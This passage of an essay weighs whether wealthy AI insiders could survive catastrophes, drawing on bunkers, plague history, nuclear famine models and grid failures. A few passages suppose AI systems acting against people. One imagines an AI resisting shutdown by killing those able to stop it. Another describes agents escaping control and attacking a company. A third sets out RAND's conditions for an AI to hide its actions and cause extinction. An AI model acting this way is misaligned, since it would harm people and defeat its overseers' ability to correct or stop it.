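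Smith also repeats, without evidence, rumours of bunkers under the homes of Bill Gates and Elon Musk. According to IMD's *What tech’s survivalist billionaires should be doing instead*, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman once guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance". This was one well-connected person's guess, and the term could cover anything from a bunker to a second passport.

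### The New Zealand plan meets a pandemic

A milder version of the pandemic Altman had planned for arrived in 2020. On 19 March, New Zealand announced that it would close its border just before midnight to almost everyone except citizens, permanent residents and their close families. Thiel could have entered because he had been a citizen since 2011. Nobody has reported that Altman had citizenship or residence, so he would probably have needed a special exemption. From April, new arrivals also had to spend two weeks in government-supervised quarantine.

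China reported the outbreak eleven weeks before New Zealand closed its border, and for most of that time an American could have got in simply by buying a ticket. But leaving in January would have meant abandoning work and family over an outbreak that might have died out. Some rich people still got in after the border closed. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, entered in January 2021 because his son needed hospital treatment, and gained residence within weeks through a visa for wealthy investors.

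New Zealand was an excellent choice of refuge. By the end of 2021 it had recorded about 50 deaths from COVID-19, or one for every 100,000 people, compared with about one for every 400 in the United States. But it was safe because it had closed its border, which would have kept Altman out. The closure protected people who were already in the country, as in American Samoa in 1918, and most of the people it protected in New Zealand were not rich.

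Local rules also hindered Thiel's preparations. According to RTÉ, his plan for a lodge set into the hills on his New Zealand land was rejected because of its effect on the landscape.

### Getting there, and staying alive inside

A shelter is useful only if its owner reaches it in time. The owner needs to recognise the danger, find a pilot and fuel, and take off while aircraft can still fly. The pilot may refuse to leave without their own family. On 11 September 2001, about an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, American officials ordered all civilian aircraft to land. A flight from California to Kauai takes roughly five hours, though Hawaii can't turn away Americans from other states the way New Zealand turned away Americans.

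Air is the first supply to run out in a closed shelter. A shelter of 5,000 square feet with ceilings 2.5 metres high holds about 1,160 cubic metres of air. If it were completely sealed, five resting people would raise the carbon dioxide to 3%, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness, in about 16 days. Most shelters therefore draw in outside air through filters, which works until the filters clog or the power fails. Water is easier to supply. Five people need about 75 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing, and a good well can provide that for decades if someone can repair the pump.

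Several years' food takes up little space. An adult who lived on rice alone would need about 210 kg a year, so five people could keep ten years' supply in one shipping container. White rice and dried beans can last for decades if sealed from air and damp, though people would need other foods to stay healthy. Fresh food from the estate would improve the diet, but growing it would require farm workers, seeds and tools, and hungry neighbours could see the fields. That would be a risk in Hawaii, for example, which imports more than 80% of its food.

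Power is harder to maintain. Running filters, pumps, lights and refrigerators at an average of 10 kilowatts would burn about 26,000 litres of diesel a year, and untreated diesel starts to deteriorate within about a year. Solar panels can work for 25 years or more, but their batteries and the inverters that convert the current often fail after 10 to 15. An owner can stock spares, but it is hard to predict which small part will break.

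Many medicines remain usable past their expiry dates. An American military programme tested stockpiled drugs and found that 88% could be used for at least a year longer, with an average extension of five and a half years. Insulin keeps less well and needs refrigeration. Even a household with a large supply of medicines would still need a surgeon to remove an appendix.

Biosphere 2, a sealed set of greenhouses in Arizona, is a useful test of how hard it is to keep an isolated shelter running. Eight trained volunteers entered in 1991 and tried to live for two years on the air, water and food inside. One cut off a fingertip in the second week and had to leave briefly for surgery. The crew lost a lot of weight and split into two hostile groups. After sixteen months the oxygen had fallen from 21% to about 14%, so managers pumped more in. A shelter that draws in outside air and stores its food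 has an easier task, but Biosphere 2 could rely on a hospital, an electricity supply and an oxygen industry outside its walls, which a shelter might not have in a catastrophe.

### Staff, families and guards

Suppose the household of five employs two technicians, a doctor, a nurse, two farm workers and six guards. If each of the twelve brings two relatives, there are 41 people to support. Ten years of food for five would last them less than 15 months, and the air in a completely sealed shelter would become dangerous in two days instead of 16. A billionaire can afford to store eight times as much, but would have to plan for the staff's families from the start.

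A shelter that excluded its employees' families would probably be short of staff. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 15% of New Orleans police officers left their posts without permission. Those who stayed had a city to serve, and the rest of the country was intact and sending help. Private employees would have much less reason to stay if their children were in danger elsewhere.

Guards present a different problem because they have weapons and could turn on their employer. Friedemann's *Billionaire apocalypse bunkers & other hideouts* reproduces the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff's account of meeting five very rich men, who had paid for a talk on the future of technology but wanted to discuss surviving a collapse. One of them had nearly finished a bunker and asked how to keep authority over his guards once money was worthless. The group considered locking up the food with combinations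 that only they knew, making guards wear disciplinary collars, and using robots instead. Rushkoff suggested treating the guards well now. He didn't name the men, so nobody can check the story.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a store of supplies is worth V, there are n guards, and a takeover would succeed with probability p. Each guard expects punishment worth c for taking part, and the owner offers each one w to stay loyal. A guard gains by joining a takeover if

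p × V / n − c > w

In normal times c is large, because the police would investigate, and w is a salary paid from outside the shelter. After a collapse c may be close to zero, and w has to come out of the shelter's own store. If six guards have a 90% chance of a successful takeover and would split the store equally, each can expect 15% of it. To match that, the owner would have to offer the guards 90% of the supplies in total.

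The model is too pessimistic in some ways. Guards may like their employer, distrust one another or fear being killed in the attempt. A shelter owner who was a doctor would also have skills that guards couldn't seize. For most of history, kings and warlords have kept armed followers, often without courts that could restrain those followers. They relied on land, marriages, shared religion and personal leadership in war, although their guards sometimes killed them. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered the Roman emperor Pertinax and auctioned the throne. A technology executive who hires guards through a security company has few of a warlord's ties to them, so the bunker owner at Rushkoff's meeting was right to worry.

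### A safe world to return to

How long people have to stay inside depends on the disaster. In 99% Invisible's *The Doom Boom*, the researcher Bradley Garrett says that builders of Cold War fallout shelters planned for a stay of 14 days. Radiation from fresh fallout decreases roughly in proportion to t^−1.2, where t is the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of its level after one hour. A family with a good basement and some tinned food could manage two weeks. In a pandemic, the stay might last a year or more, until a vaccine is available. After a large nuclear war, smoke could reduce harvests for up to a decade.

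Sellers of bunkers tend to ignore these differences. Ron Hubbard, a Texan manufacturer, told Fortune (2024) that his products were good for anything from a tornado to a pandemic. The Independent reports that $3 million buys a flat in a former missile silo in Kansas, surrounded by nine feet of reinforced concrete. The concrete helps against blast and radiation, but it has little effect on how many years residents can stay underground.

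Most research on refuges is about how humanity could recover from a catastrophe, which is an easier test to pass than keeping a particular rich person alive. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson assumed that about a hundred survivors might be enough to start again. He thought they might have to live as hunter-gatherers, in which case it could make sense to put real hunter-gatherers in the refuge, and executives would be a poor choice. In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead found only a narrow range of disasters in which purpose-built refuges would make the difference. Submarine crews, existing bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection.

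*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) scores island nations from 0 to 1 on features such as remoteness, population, food, energy and political stability. Australia scored highest at 0.71, then New Zealand at 0.68 and Iceland at 0.64. Boyd and Wilson's later work on nuclear winter also favoured Australia and New Zealand because both could probably still feed themselves. New Zealand would have trouble running machinery, though, because it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its refined fuel.

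A country solves several of a bunker's problems, since it has thousands of doctors, and police whose families already live there. The rulers of Savoy used this kind of refuge during the Italian plague of 1630, when their court left infected Turin for Cherasco, a town that Alfani notes escaped the epidemic entirely. But the people of a refuge decide whom to admit, and they may refuse. IMD warns of the opposite danger, that outsiders may force their way in. It cites Jared Diamond's account of Norse Greenland, in which starving outsiders overwhelmed the last well-supplied settlement. That ending is conjecture, and chemical evidence from Norse bones contradicts another part of the account, that the settlers starved because they insisted on beef. The evidence shows that they came to eat a great deal of seal.

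A private shelter needs eight things to work at once: timely travel, air and water, food, power, medicine, staff, guards and a safe world outside. As an illustration, if each had an independent 90% chance of lasting long enough, the chance of all eight lasting would be 0.9^8, or 43%. For a 90% chance overall, each would need to be nearly 99% reliable. One failure might not kill everyone, and in a mild disaster all eight would probably hold. But a collapse severe enough to stop fuel deliveries would also make spare parts, medicines and loyal guards harder to find.

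### Did fortunes survive the plague?

If wealth keeps its value after the disaster, the shelter's owner can add to the supplies bought beforehand, pay the guards and hire a surgeon. The Black Death is a good test of whether wealth keeps its value, because the plague killed a large share of Europe's people but left land, buildings and equipment untouched (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, 2020).

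A simple model that Alfani uses predicts that landowners would lose ground. Suppose output Y comes from land R and labour L, so that Y = A × R^α × L^β, where A stands for technology and α + β = 1. If land and labour each earn what an extra unit adds to output, the rent of an acre is αY/R and the wage is βY/L. The ratio of rent to wages is therefore

r/w = (α/β) × (L/R)

If half the workers die and the land remains, the ratio of workers to land halves. With α and β both at 0.5, wages rise by 41% and rents fall by 29%. The historian Walter Scheidel, whom Alfani quotes, says the income of English landlords fell by 20 to 30% in the first half of the fifteenth century. But the great lords kept their standing.

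Wealth became more equal too. In the Tuscan city of Prato, the Gini index of wealth, which runs from 0 if all households own the same amount to 1 if one household owns everything, fell from 0.703 in 1325 to 0.487 in 1356. In the nearby village of Santa Maria Impruneta, it fell from 0.556 to 0.357. Besides wages, Alfani gives two main reasons: inheritance rules divided estates among several heirs, and many heirs sold property they couldn't use, so ordinary people could buy land and houses cheaply.

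Despite this levelling, an heir could own a smaller share of the city's wealth than their parents had and still live very well, because when half the population dies and the property remains, there is twice as much property per survivor. The levelling in Prato was temporary. Its Gini index had risen to 0.630 by 1394 and reached 0.743 in 1402, higher than before the plague, though it later settled at a lower level. In Albi, in southern France, the index barely moved, from 0.637 to 0.628.

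By the seventeenth century the rich had better legal protection. Italian families increasingly used the *fideicommissum*, an arrangement that passed a set of properties intact from one generation to the next. The plague of 1629–31 killed around 60% of the people in Padua and Verona, yet Alfani finds no fall in wealth inequality in either city between about 1600 and 1650. A short dip might not show up in records that far apart. In Ivrea, where historians can follow wealth year by year, inequality dropped during the epidemic but had more than recovered by 1632. In Milan, wages didn't rise after the plague, perhaps because it killed so many merchants and skilled workers that demand for labour fell along with supply.

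Force could also protect elite incomes. In central Mexico, repeated epidemics after the Spanish conquest may have killed more than 80% of the population, but wages stayed flat throughout the sixteenth century. Scheidel attributes this to the Spanish forcing people to work. So an elite can keep much of its wealth even when a huge share of the population dies, if courts, officials or soldiers still enforce its claims. Alfani contrasts epidemics with major wars, which destroy property, and with the fall of the Roman Empire in the west, which destroyed the institutions that protected property. Those disasters reduced inequality much more reliably than epidemics did.

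### What a share is worth after a collapse

The fortunes of AI insiders depend unusually heavily on institutions. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company, and its founders' wealth is mostly shares in it. A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, so it has value only if the company can earn money and someone will enforce that claim.

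Suppose a company earns $10 a share each year, and investors want a 5% return. Ignoring growth, the share is worth $10 / 0.05, or $200. If a catastrophe kills 30% of the company's customers but leaves everything else working, profits might fall to $7 a share and the share price to $140. If frightened investors also demand a 10% return, the price falls to $70. A rich owner would lose nearly two-thirds of their fortune but could still outbid almost everyone for food or a doctor. If the data centres stop and no court or exchange reopens, the share is worth nothing. Data centres usually keep only a few days' fuel for their backup generators, so they could stop soon after the grid failed.

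Bank deposits are also entries in computer systems. The American government insures them up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, but the guarantee depends on the government being able to honour it, and it doesn't stop food prices from rising. Banknotes would work as long as sellers expected other people to accept them. Even if the government survived, it could requisition food, fuel, aircraft or companies from the rich in an emergency.

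Altman's gold avoids most of these problems because he could spend it without a bank or computer. He would still need to find a seller with food to spare. During the siege of Leningrad, people traded jewellery and pianos for small amounts of bread. Gold would probably be more valuable later, once trade had resumed and survivors had more food than they needed.

Land can produce food, but owning it depends on other people's consent or on force. In December 2016 companies controlled by Zuckerberg went to court to settle who owned several small plots inside the Kauai estate. Hawaiian families had passed some of these plots down for generations. The companies dropped the cases a month later after local protests. Without a court, whether Zuckerberg kept the other 2,300 acres would depend on the guards and on the island's other residents, who number about 70,000.

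## How far the evidence carries over to AI catastrophes

Whether a remote estate is worth having depends on the kind of catastrophe. AI could cause an epidemic, a war, a famine or a campaign of killing, and wealth has had very different effects on survival in each.

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a report in 2025 on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. It thought pandemics and some very powerful greenhouse gases could in principle kill everyone, but the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get human help while hiding its actions, and keep operating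 after society collapsed.

Killing 30% or even 90% of humanity would require much less than killing everyone. It could happen by accident or because people misused AI, and nobody would have to track down the last survivors. RAND's team studied only complete extinction, so it did not estimate the likelihood of these smaller disasters. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found that AI could still cause considerable devastation if it had access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. AI has improved greatly since the report, so the report's view of its abilities is dated, but people still live almost everywhere, which is the main obstacle to extinction.

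### Five questions

Past disasters suggest five questions to ask about each scenario. Would people have warning? Could they avoid exposure? How long would they have to avoid it? Would their protection depend on a working society? Would someone choose the victims? The table gives short answers for four scenarios, with the pandemic split in two because the answers depend so much on how soon people notice it.

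| Scenario | Warning | Avoiding exposure | For how long | Need for a working society | Chosen victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pandemic | Days or weeks | Possible for those who isolate early | A year or more | High after stores run out | Probably not |
| Unnoticed pandemic | None until many people have caught it | Only by luck or existing isolation | Unknown | High | Probably not |
| Nuclear war | Minutes, or weeks if a crisis comes first | Possible far from targets, in a country that can feed itself | Up to a decade | High, mainly for food | Places more than people |
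| Loss of power, payments and transport | Little or none | Possible with a secure source of food | Months or years | Very high | No |
| Directed killing | Months if persecution builds up, otherwise none | Only beyond the killers' reach | Until the killers lose power | Low, but hiding needs helpers | Yes |

### An insider's risk in numbers

The next table applies the formula q = 1 − (1 − m)^h to disasters that kill 30% and 90% of people. As before, m is the general death rate, h is the insider's hazard ratio and q is the insider's chance of death.

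| h | Insider's risk if 30% die | Insider's risk if 90% die | Historical evidence near this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 37% | Mexico's best-paid formal workers during COVID-19, compared with the worst paid |
| 0.5 | 16% | 68% | English landholders in the Black Death (about 0.4) and Venetian nobles in 1630 (0.4 to 0.6) |
| 1.5 | 41% | 97% | People from better-educated families in Rwanda in 1994 (about 1.4) and urban families in Cambodia (about 1.7) |

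These values of h are illustrative, because nobody has measured a hazard ratio for AI insiders and some of the historical figures are risk ratios, which are only roughly comparable to hazard ratios. The evidence for 0.2 is the weakest. The Mexican figure compares the two ends of the pay scale, which exaggerates the advantage over people in general, and it comes from a disaster that killed far less than 1% of people. The plague figures are a better guide to a catastrophe on this scale because they come from epidemics that killed a third or more of the local population.

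An insider wouldn't know in advance which of the three values applied. If all were equally likely, the insider's average risk of dying would be 22% when 30% of people die and 67% when 90% do. Both risks are lower than the general population's but still high.

### A pandemic made with AI help

AI could make biological weapons easier to build, mainly by giving people knowledge they lack, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The protection wealth offers against such a weapon would depend on how far the infection has spread when people notice it.

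Suppose a disease would eventually infect 60% of people and kill half of those it infects, a general death rate of 30%. Let s be the share of insiders who have caught it by the time of the alarm. If all the others then isolate perfectly until the danger has passed, an insider's risk is

q = s × case fatality

If insiders catch the disease as often as everyone else before the alarm, their risk depends on when the alarm comes. Their risk is 0.05% if one person in a thousand has caught the disease by then, and 20% (an h of about 0.63) if 40% have. The second risk is 400 times the first, with the same shelter and the same disease.

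People would probably notice a fast, deadly outbreak early, because many patients would reach hospital within weeks, but they would then have little time to act. Infections grow from one per million people to one per thousand in ten doublings. That would take about four months at the speed of a London plague, but less than a month at the speed of early COVID-19 outbreaks. An insider with a private aircraft could still leave in that time, if a safe country would let them in.

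The Black Death is the closest historical case, because it killed a comparable share of people and the rich survived mainly by avoiding infection. It suggests an h of about 0.5 for someone who takes sensible precautions. Someone already in a country that closed its border in time could do much better, whatever their wealth.

The comparison fails for supplies, because a medieval landowner's household could live on grain from the estate, while an executive relies on deliveries. COVID-19 is misleading here because it killed too few drivers and packers to stop deliveries. If half of infected people died, many of these workers would reasonably refuse to go to work. Laboratories and factories would also lose staff, so a vaccine could take much longer than it did in 2020. An insider's h could therefore be very low in the first few months and rise as stockpiles ran out.

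Survivors of a very deadly outbreak would have more stored food per person than survivors of a famine. If 90% of people died within a few weeks, six months' food for the whole population would feed the survivors for five years, provided it kept that long and they could reach it. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* argues that even a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be fairly unlikely to end humanity, and that survivors would return to traditional agriculture. A surviving executive would then need to farm or have something to offer farmers.

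RAND's team thought that communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle to an AI trying to kill everyone with pathogens. Remote islanders and herders are already isolated, without having to pay for it. A billionaire's estate with regular flights and a changing staff would be less isolated, at least until the owner closed it to outsiders.

In an unnoticed outbreak, rich people wouldn't know to buy protection until many people had caught the disease. The nearest real example is HIV, which had spread for decades before American doctors first described AIDS in 1981. People typically carried it for about ten years before they became seriously ill. The comparison is imperfect because HIV spreads mainly through sex, blood and childbirth, so most people never encountered it. Frequent travel could also put insiders at greater risk than other people, as skiing holidays exposed well-off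 Belgians to COVID-19 in February 2020. The value of h could then be close to 1, or even above it.

Better monitoring would shorten the unnoticed phase. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that AI could help design networks that detect new diseases in wastewater sooner, but that these networks still have uneven coverage and rely on incomplete databases of known organisms. An AI company may also notice suspicious requests from its own customers, but it would not see requests to a rival's model or to one that people had downloaded to run themselves.

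### Nuclear war brought on or worsened by AI

Researchers disagree about how much AI raises the risk of nuclear war. In November 2025 RAND summarised six ways in which AI could cause a major war and judged them unlikely to do so directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear deterrence discourages attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) raises more concern about countries that don't yet have the bomb. In its model, the ten-year chance of undetected proliferation is about 16% if AI has limited effects, but rises to 76% if AI is transformative and more states try to take advantage of it. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about how AI would help states build weapons and help inspectors find them.

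The table shows results from climate and crop models for four nuclear wars. The models assume that countries stop trading food and feed half of their livestock grain to people. The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
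| India and Pakistan, larger | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 33% |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 40% |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 85% |

Death rates of 30% and 90% therefore roughly match a large regional nuclear war and a full-scale one. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) still uses the same range of 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough food.

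In a nuclear war, blast and hunger would affect insiders very differently. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. If a false alarm or a faulty AI system started the war, few people would have time to travel, so survival would depend on where people happened to be. Hiroshima provides the best evidence about those first minutes.

Modern warheads are usually more powerful, but the distance at which blast does a given amount of damage rises only with the cube root of the explosive power. The largest war scenario in the table has weapons of 100 kilotons, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima, so the distances increase by a factor of (100/15)^(1/3), or about 1.9. At Hiroshima, 86% of people within one kilometre died, and the equivalent distance for a 100-kiloton weapon would be about 1.9 kilometres. Someone more than five kilometres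 from a single explosion would probably survive the blast. However, burns and fires would reach further than this rule implies, and an attacker could use several warheads on one city.

A crisis lasting weeks would give insiders time to leave, if they judged the danger correctly. Britain's private evacuees had money and faced a clear threat in 1939, but many went home months before the bombing began.

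Most deaths would come later, from hunger. The soot would affect the climate for about a decade, most severely in the first few years. In a war between India and Pakistan that produced 27 million tonnes of soot, crop calories would fall by 30 to 86% in the nuclear-armed countries further north, including the United States, Russia and China, and by less than 10% in India, Pakistan and Israel. After the largest war, most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive to the end of the second year. Australia would be an exception, because its people rely heavily on wheat, which would grow there almost as well as before, or better. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries.

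The 1943 Bengal famine fits this stage fairly well. Other Indian provinces held on to their food, much as the modelers assume countries would after a nuclear war. But a determined government could have brought in rice from elsewhere in India, which had plenty. After a full-scale nuclear war, nearly every exporting country would be short of food at once.

The assumption about trade may be too pessimistic. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes other research in which trade continues, people adapt quickly on a large scale, and many or even all of the famine deaths are avoidable. It also gives a reason to expect worse results than the climate models predict, since countries hit by nuclear weapons would produce less fertiliser and pesticide.

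An insider would have to survive both the attack and the famine. In the largest war, about 84% of those who survived the attack would starve. Suppose an insider in San Francisco has an even chance of surviving the attack, and then an h of 0.2 in the famine, thanks to stored food and a flight south. Their chance of surviving both would be

0.5 × 0.16^0.2 = 0.35

The insider's risk of death would be 65%, compared with 85% for people in general, equivalent to an overall h of about 0.56. The 50% chance of surviving the attack is a guess. Most people live far from any target and would survive the attack. Living in San Francisco would therefore offset much of the insider's advantage in the famine, and an ordinary Australian could well be safer than a billionaire in California.

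### When power, payments and transport fail

An AI agent, or people using AI, might attack computer networks and cut off power and communications across a large area. Without electricity, shops can't take card payments and water companies struggle to pump and treat water. Filling stations can't pump fuel, so lorries stop delivering food. If the failure lasted for months, people in cities would start to go hungry even after a good harvest.

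Several attacks in 2026 showed parts of this process. In March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* says the damage was moderate, but the strikes disrupted services from banking to consumer apps. In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. Many Russians had trouble making payments, sending emails and finding their way around, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

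Nobody starved as a result, since power stations, shops and roads still worked. Most of Amazon's customers recovered from backups or copies in other regions, but Amazon could not restore data held only at two of the sites. A catastrophe would require many regions to fail at once. The cloud industry is concentrated enough that this is a serious concern. Skopenow (2026), a company that sells investigation software, says three American firms control about 63% of the market and quotes a witness who called this "a systemic single point of failure".

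Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, caused the longest large blackout in a rich country. Some residents had no power for almost eleven months. Researchers attributed nearly 3,000 excess deaths to the storm and its aftermath, about one for every 1,100 residents. But the mainland United States could send food, fuel and generators. If every state had lost power at once, the death rate would have been much higher, though it isn't clear that it would have reached 30%.

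The country might still have plenty of food. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) finds that large reserves would give the United States time to develop other sources of food if all its crops failed, and that its varied industry might keep most production going without trade. A long power failure would instead leave crops in the silos but stop the industry that processes and moves them, so nobody could deliver the grain San Francisco would depend on.

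Of all disasters, a famine in which markets still work favours the rich most. An h of 0.2 might be too high for such a famine, given the ninefold gap in excess deaths at Companiganj in 1975. AI insiders would have that kind of advantage only while they could exchange their wealth for food. Once nobody accepted shares or bank deposits, their h would be close to 1.

The siege of Leningrad, where rations mattered more than money, may therefore be a better comparison than Bengal, although the Soviet government still controlled the city and kept some supplies coming. In a modern collapse, a government might give priority to engineers who could restart the grid. AI staff might also qualify if their systems could help with repairs, but a large shareholder with no relevant skills would have no claim to priority. Even insiders with stored food could catch infections from untreated water or hungry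 people outside.

### Killing directed by AI or its commanders

If a government, an armed group or an AI system chose its victims, it might target insiders, who in the scenarios so far could hope that nobody was trying to kill them in particular. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the 2025 report, argues that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, and that many genocides required only simple technology.

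Who survived would depend largely on what the killers wanted. A dictator with AI-controlled weapons might protect the people who built them, as long as those people remained loyal and useful. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown would have a reason to kill the people most able to shut it down or build a rival. AI founders and senior engineers would be among its likeliest targets, and a farmer with no connection to AI would be in much less danger unless the system intended to kill everyone.

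The closest historical case for insiders under a ruler who distrusts them is Stalin's purges, in which Central Committee members faced about a hundred times the average adult's risk of execution. If killers targeted insiders that precisely, an h of 1.5 would be far too low. With an h of 5, an insider would have an 83% chance of dying in a catastrophe that killed 30% of people.

Cambodia is a better match for mass killing in which class affects the risk of death but doesn't determine who dies. The Cambodian and Rwandan figures are the main reasons for using 1.5 as an illustration, but neither measures the effect of great wealth.

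Useful skills could sometimes save people whose rank had put them in danger. Soviet police arrested the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev in 1938 and sent him to a labour camp, then moved him to a prison where engineers designed aircraft. He survived and later led the Soviet space programme. An AI system or a new ruler that still needed people to run power stations and repair machines might likewise spare technicians, but chief executives would be easier to replace.

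The historical cases may overstate the chance of escaping an AI catastrophe. The Khmer Rouge and the Nazis needed large numbers of people to find, guard and kill their victims, and both regimes controlled a limited area. Some people survived because a guard took a bribe, a neighbour hid them or another country let them in. AI systems could search phone records, camera footage and property registers with far fewer people, and drones can't be bribed. An AI system with worldwide reach might leave no safe country, but one that had to fight armies for territory, or still depended on human workers, might leave many places alone for years.

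### Early knowledge, remote work and robots

AI insiders have some advantages that past elites lacked. A London merchant in 1665 had to wait for news of deaths in the suburbs, but AI insiders see new models before the public does and may hear of dangerous test results or security breaches months before anyone else.

Someone can know that a technology is dangerous without knowing when to leave, though. Suppose one alarm in fifty precedes a real catastrophe, and an insider goes to a refuge for a month after each alarm. On average, they would spend more than four years there, including the month after the real alarm. Few chief executives could keep their jobs if they were away that much. Many would probably ignore most alarms, and the real one could look much like the others.

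Insiders can also miss warnings. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and that it missed warnings before the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. If the allegations are correct, a company can have the relevant evidence and still fail to act in time.

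Some insiders would also be under pressure to stay. If an AI system went out of control, governments would want its developers to help stop it, and those developers might have to work at the company's offices or data centres while other people were leaving. Carmagnola's two richest citizens similarly stayed to run the town's plague defences in 1630.

Remote work is a clearer advantage, particularly in a pandemic. A software executive can run a company from an island, at least while the power and internet last. But millions of office workers can also work from home, so remote work would give insiders a bigger safety advantage over shop assistants and drivers than over other professionals.

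Control of AI and robots might make up for a shortage of staff. An AI system could diagnose an illness, plan repairs or watch for intruders. Robots that could grow food or guard a gate would make their owner less dependent on employees, including armed guards. A cautious owner would still need people for surgery and difficult repairs, and spare parts for the robots.

These machines need computers and electricity. A single rack of Nvidia's recent AI servers can use about 120 kilowatts, twelve times the average power of the shelter described earlier. A smaller model could run on a desktop computer using about one kilowatt, but would be less capable than the systems the owner was used to. The largest models run in data centres, so an insider could lose access to them early in a collapse.

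AI tools would help their owners most in a pandemic or famine unrelated to a loss of control over AI. If the catastrophe began because AI systems stopped obeying people, robot guards could be as dangerous as disloyal human guards. Owners would then have to disconnect the protection that set them apart from earlier elites.

### Known addresses and valuable targets

Fame already puts AI insiders in danger. On 10 April 2026 a man travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to a federal complaint described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that he threw a firebomb at two neighbouring houses Altman owned, then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Police found him with a document that called for killing AI executives and investors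 and listed names and what he believed were their addresses, HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026) reports.

Nobody was hurt. California prosecutors charged the man with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty and that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing.

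Other threats followed. Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed". *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that the incident ended without violence or an arrest. It also describes an online threat to torture Anthropic employees' children.

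A handful of incidents is too few to estimate a death rate, and in normal times guards and police probably keep the absolute risk to a well-known executive low. The police response matters most for judging a catastrophe, because officers arrested the suspect at OpenAI's headquarters on the day of the attack but might be unable to respond after a collapse, when anyone who had saved a list of addresses would still have it.

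A catastrophe could also create more attackers, because people who had lost their families might blame AI companies. In Milan in 1630, frightened officials executed a public health commissioner and a barber on false charges of spreading plague. If an AI company really had caused a disaster, its leaders would have more to fear. An insider's h could then rise above 1 even in a pandemic or famine that otherwise killed indiscriminately.

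AI companies also hold secrets that rivals and governments want. In October 2026 federal prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of planting a listening device at the company's headquarters, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). Spying is rarely deadly, but in a war, people who know how to build advanced AI could be targeted for capture or assassination.

Insiders' equipment is already a target. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 wartime attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026. It also mentions an attempted arson at a site in Vilnius, Lithuania, the next day, though the attackers were probably after equipment for the Starlink satellite network. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) notes that data centres are protected against intruders but not against drones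 and missiles. These strikes threaten insiders' wealth and tools more than their lives, since executives rarely live beside the servers.

The servers may be more widely dispersed than the people who own them. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says developers plan to build 67% of new American data centres in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google's and Meta's are within about an hour's drive. A few warheads on the San Francisco Bay Area could kill a large share of the world's AI insiders in one day, including many who own safer houses elsewhere.

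## Whether partial protection weakens the motive to prevent catastrophe

An insider with a safe house far from San Francisco has less to fear from a catastrophe than the neighbours do, and so perhaps less reason to prevent one. This inference assumes that insiders can lower their own risk of dying, that they know they can, and that they decide what to build partly by that risk. If all three are true, insiders will accept more danger to everyone else than they would without protection.

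A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let d be the amount by which a project raises the chance of a catastrophe, and q the insider's own chance of dying if it happens. Let a be the largest risk of death the insider would run for what the project brings them. Self-interest then permits the project as long as

d × q < a, or d < a / q

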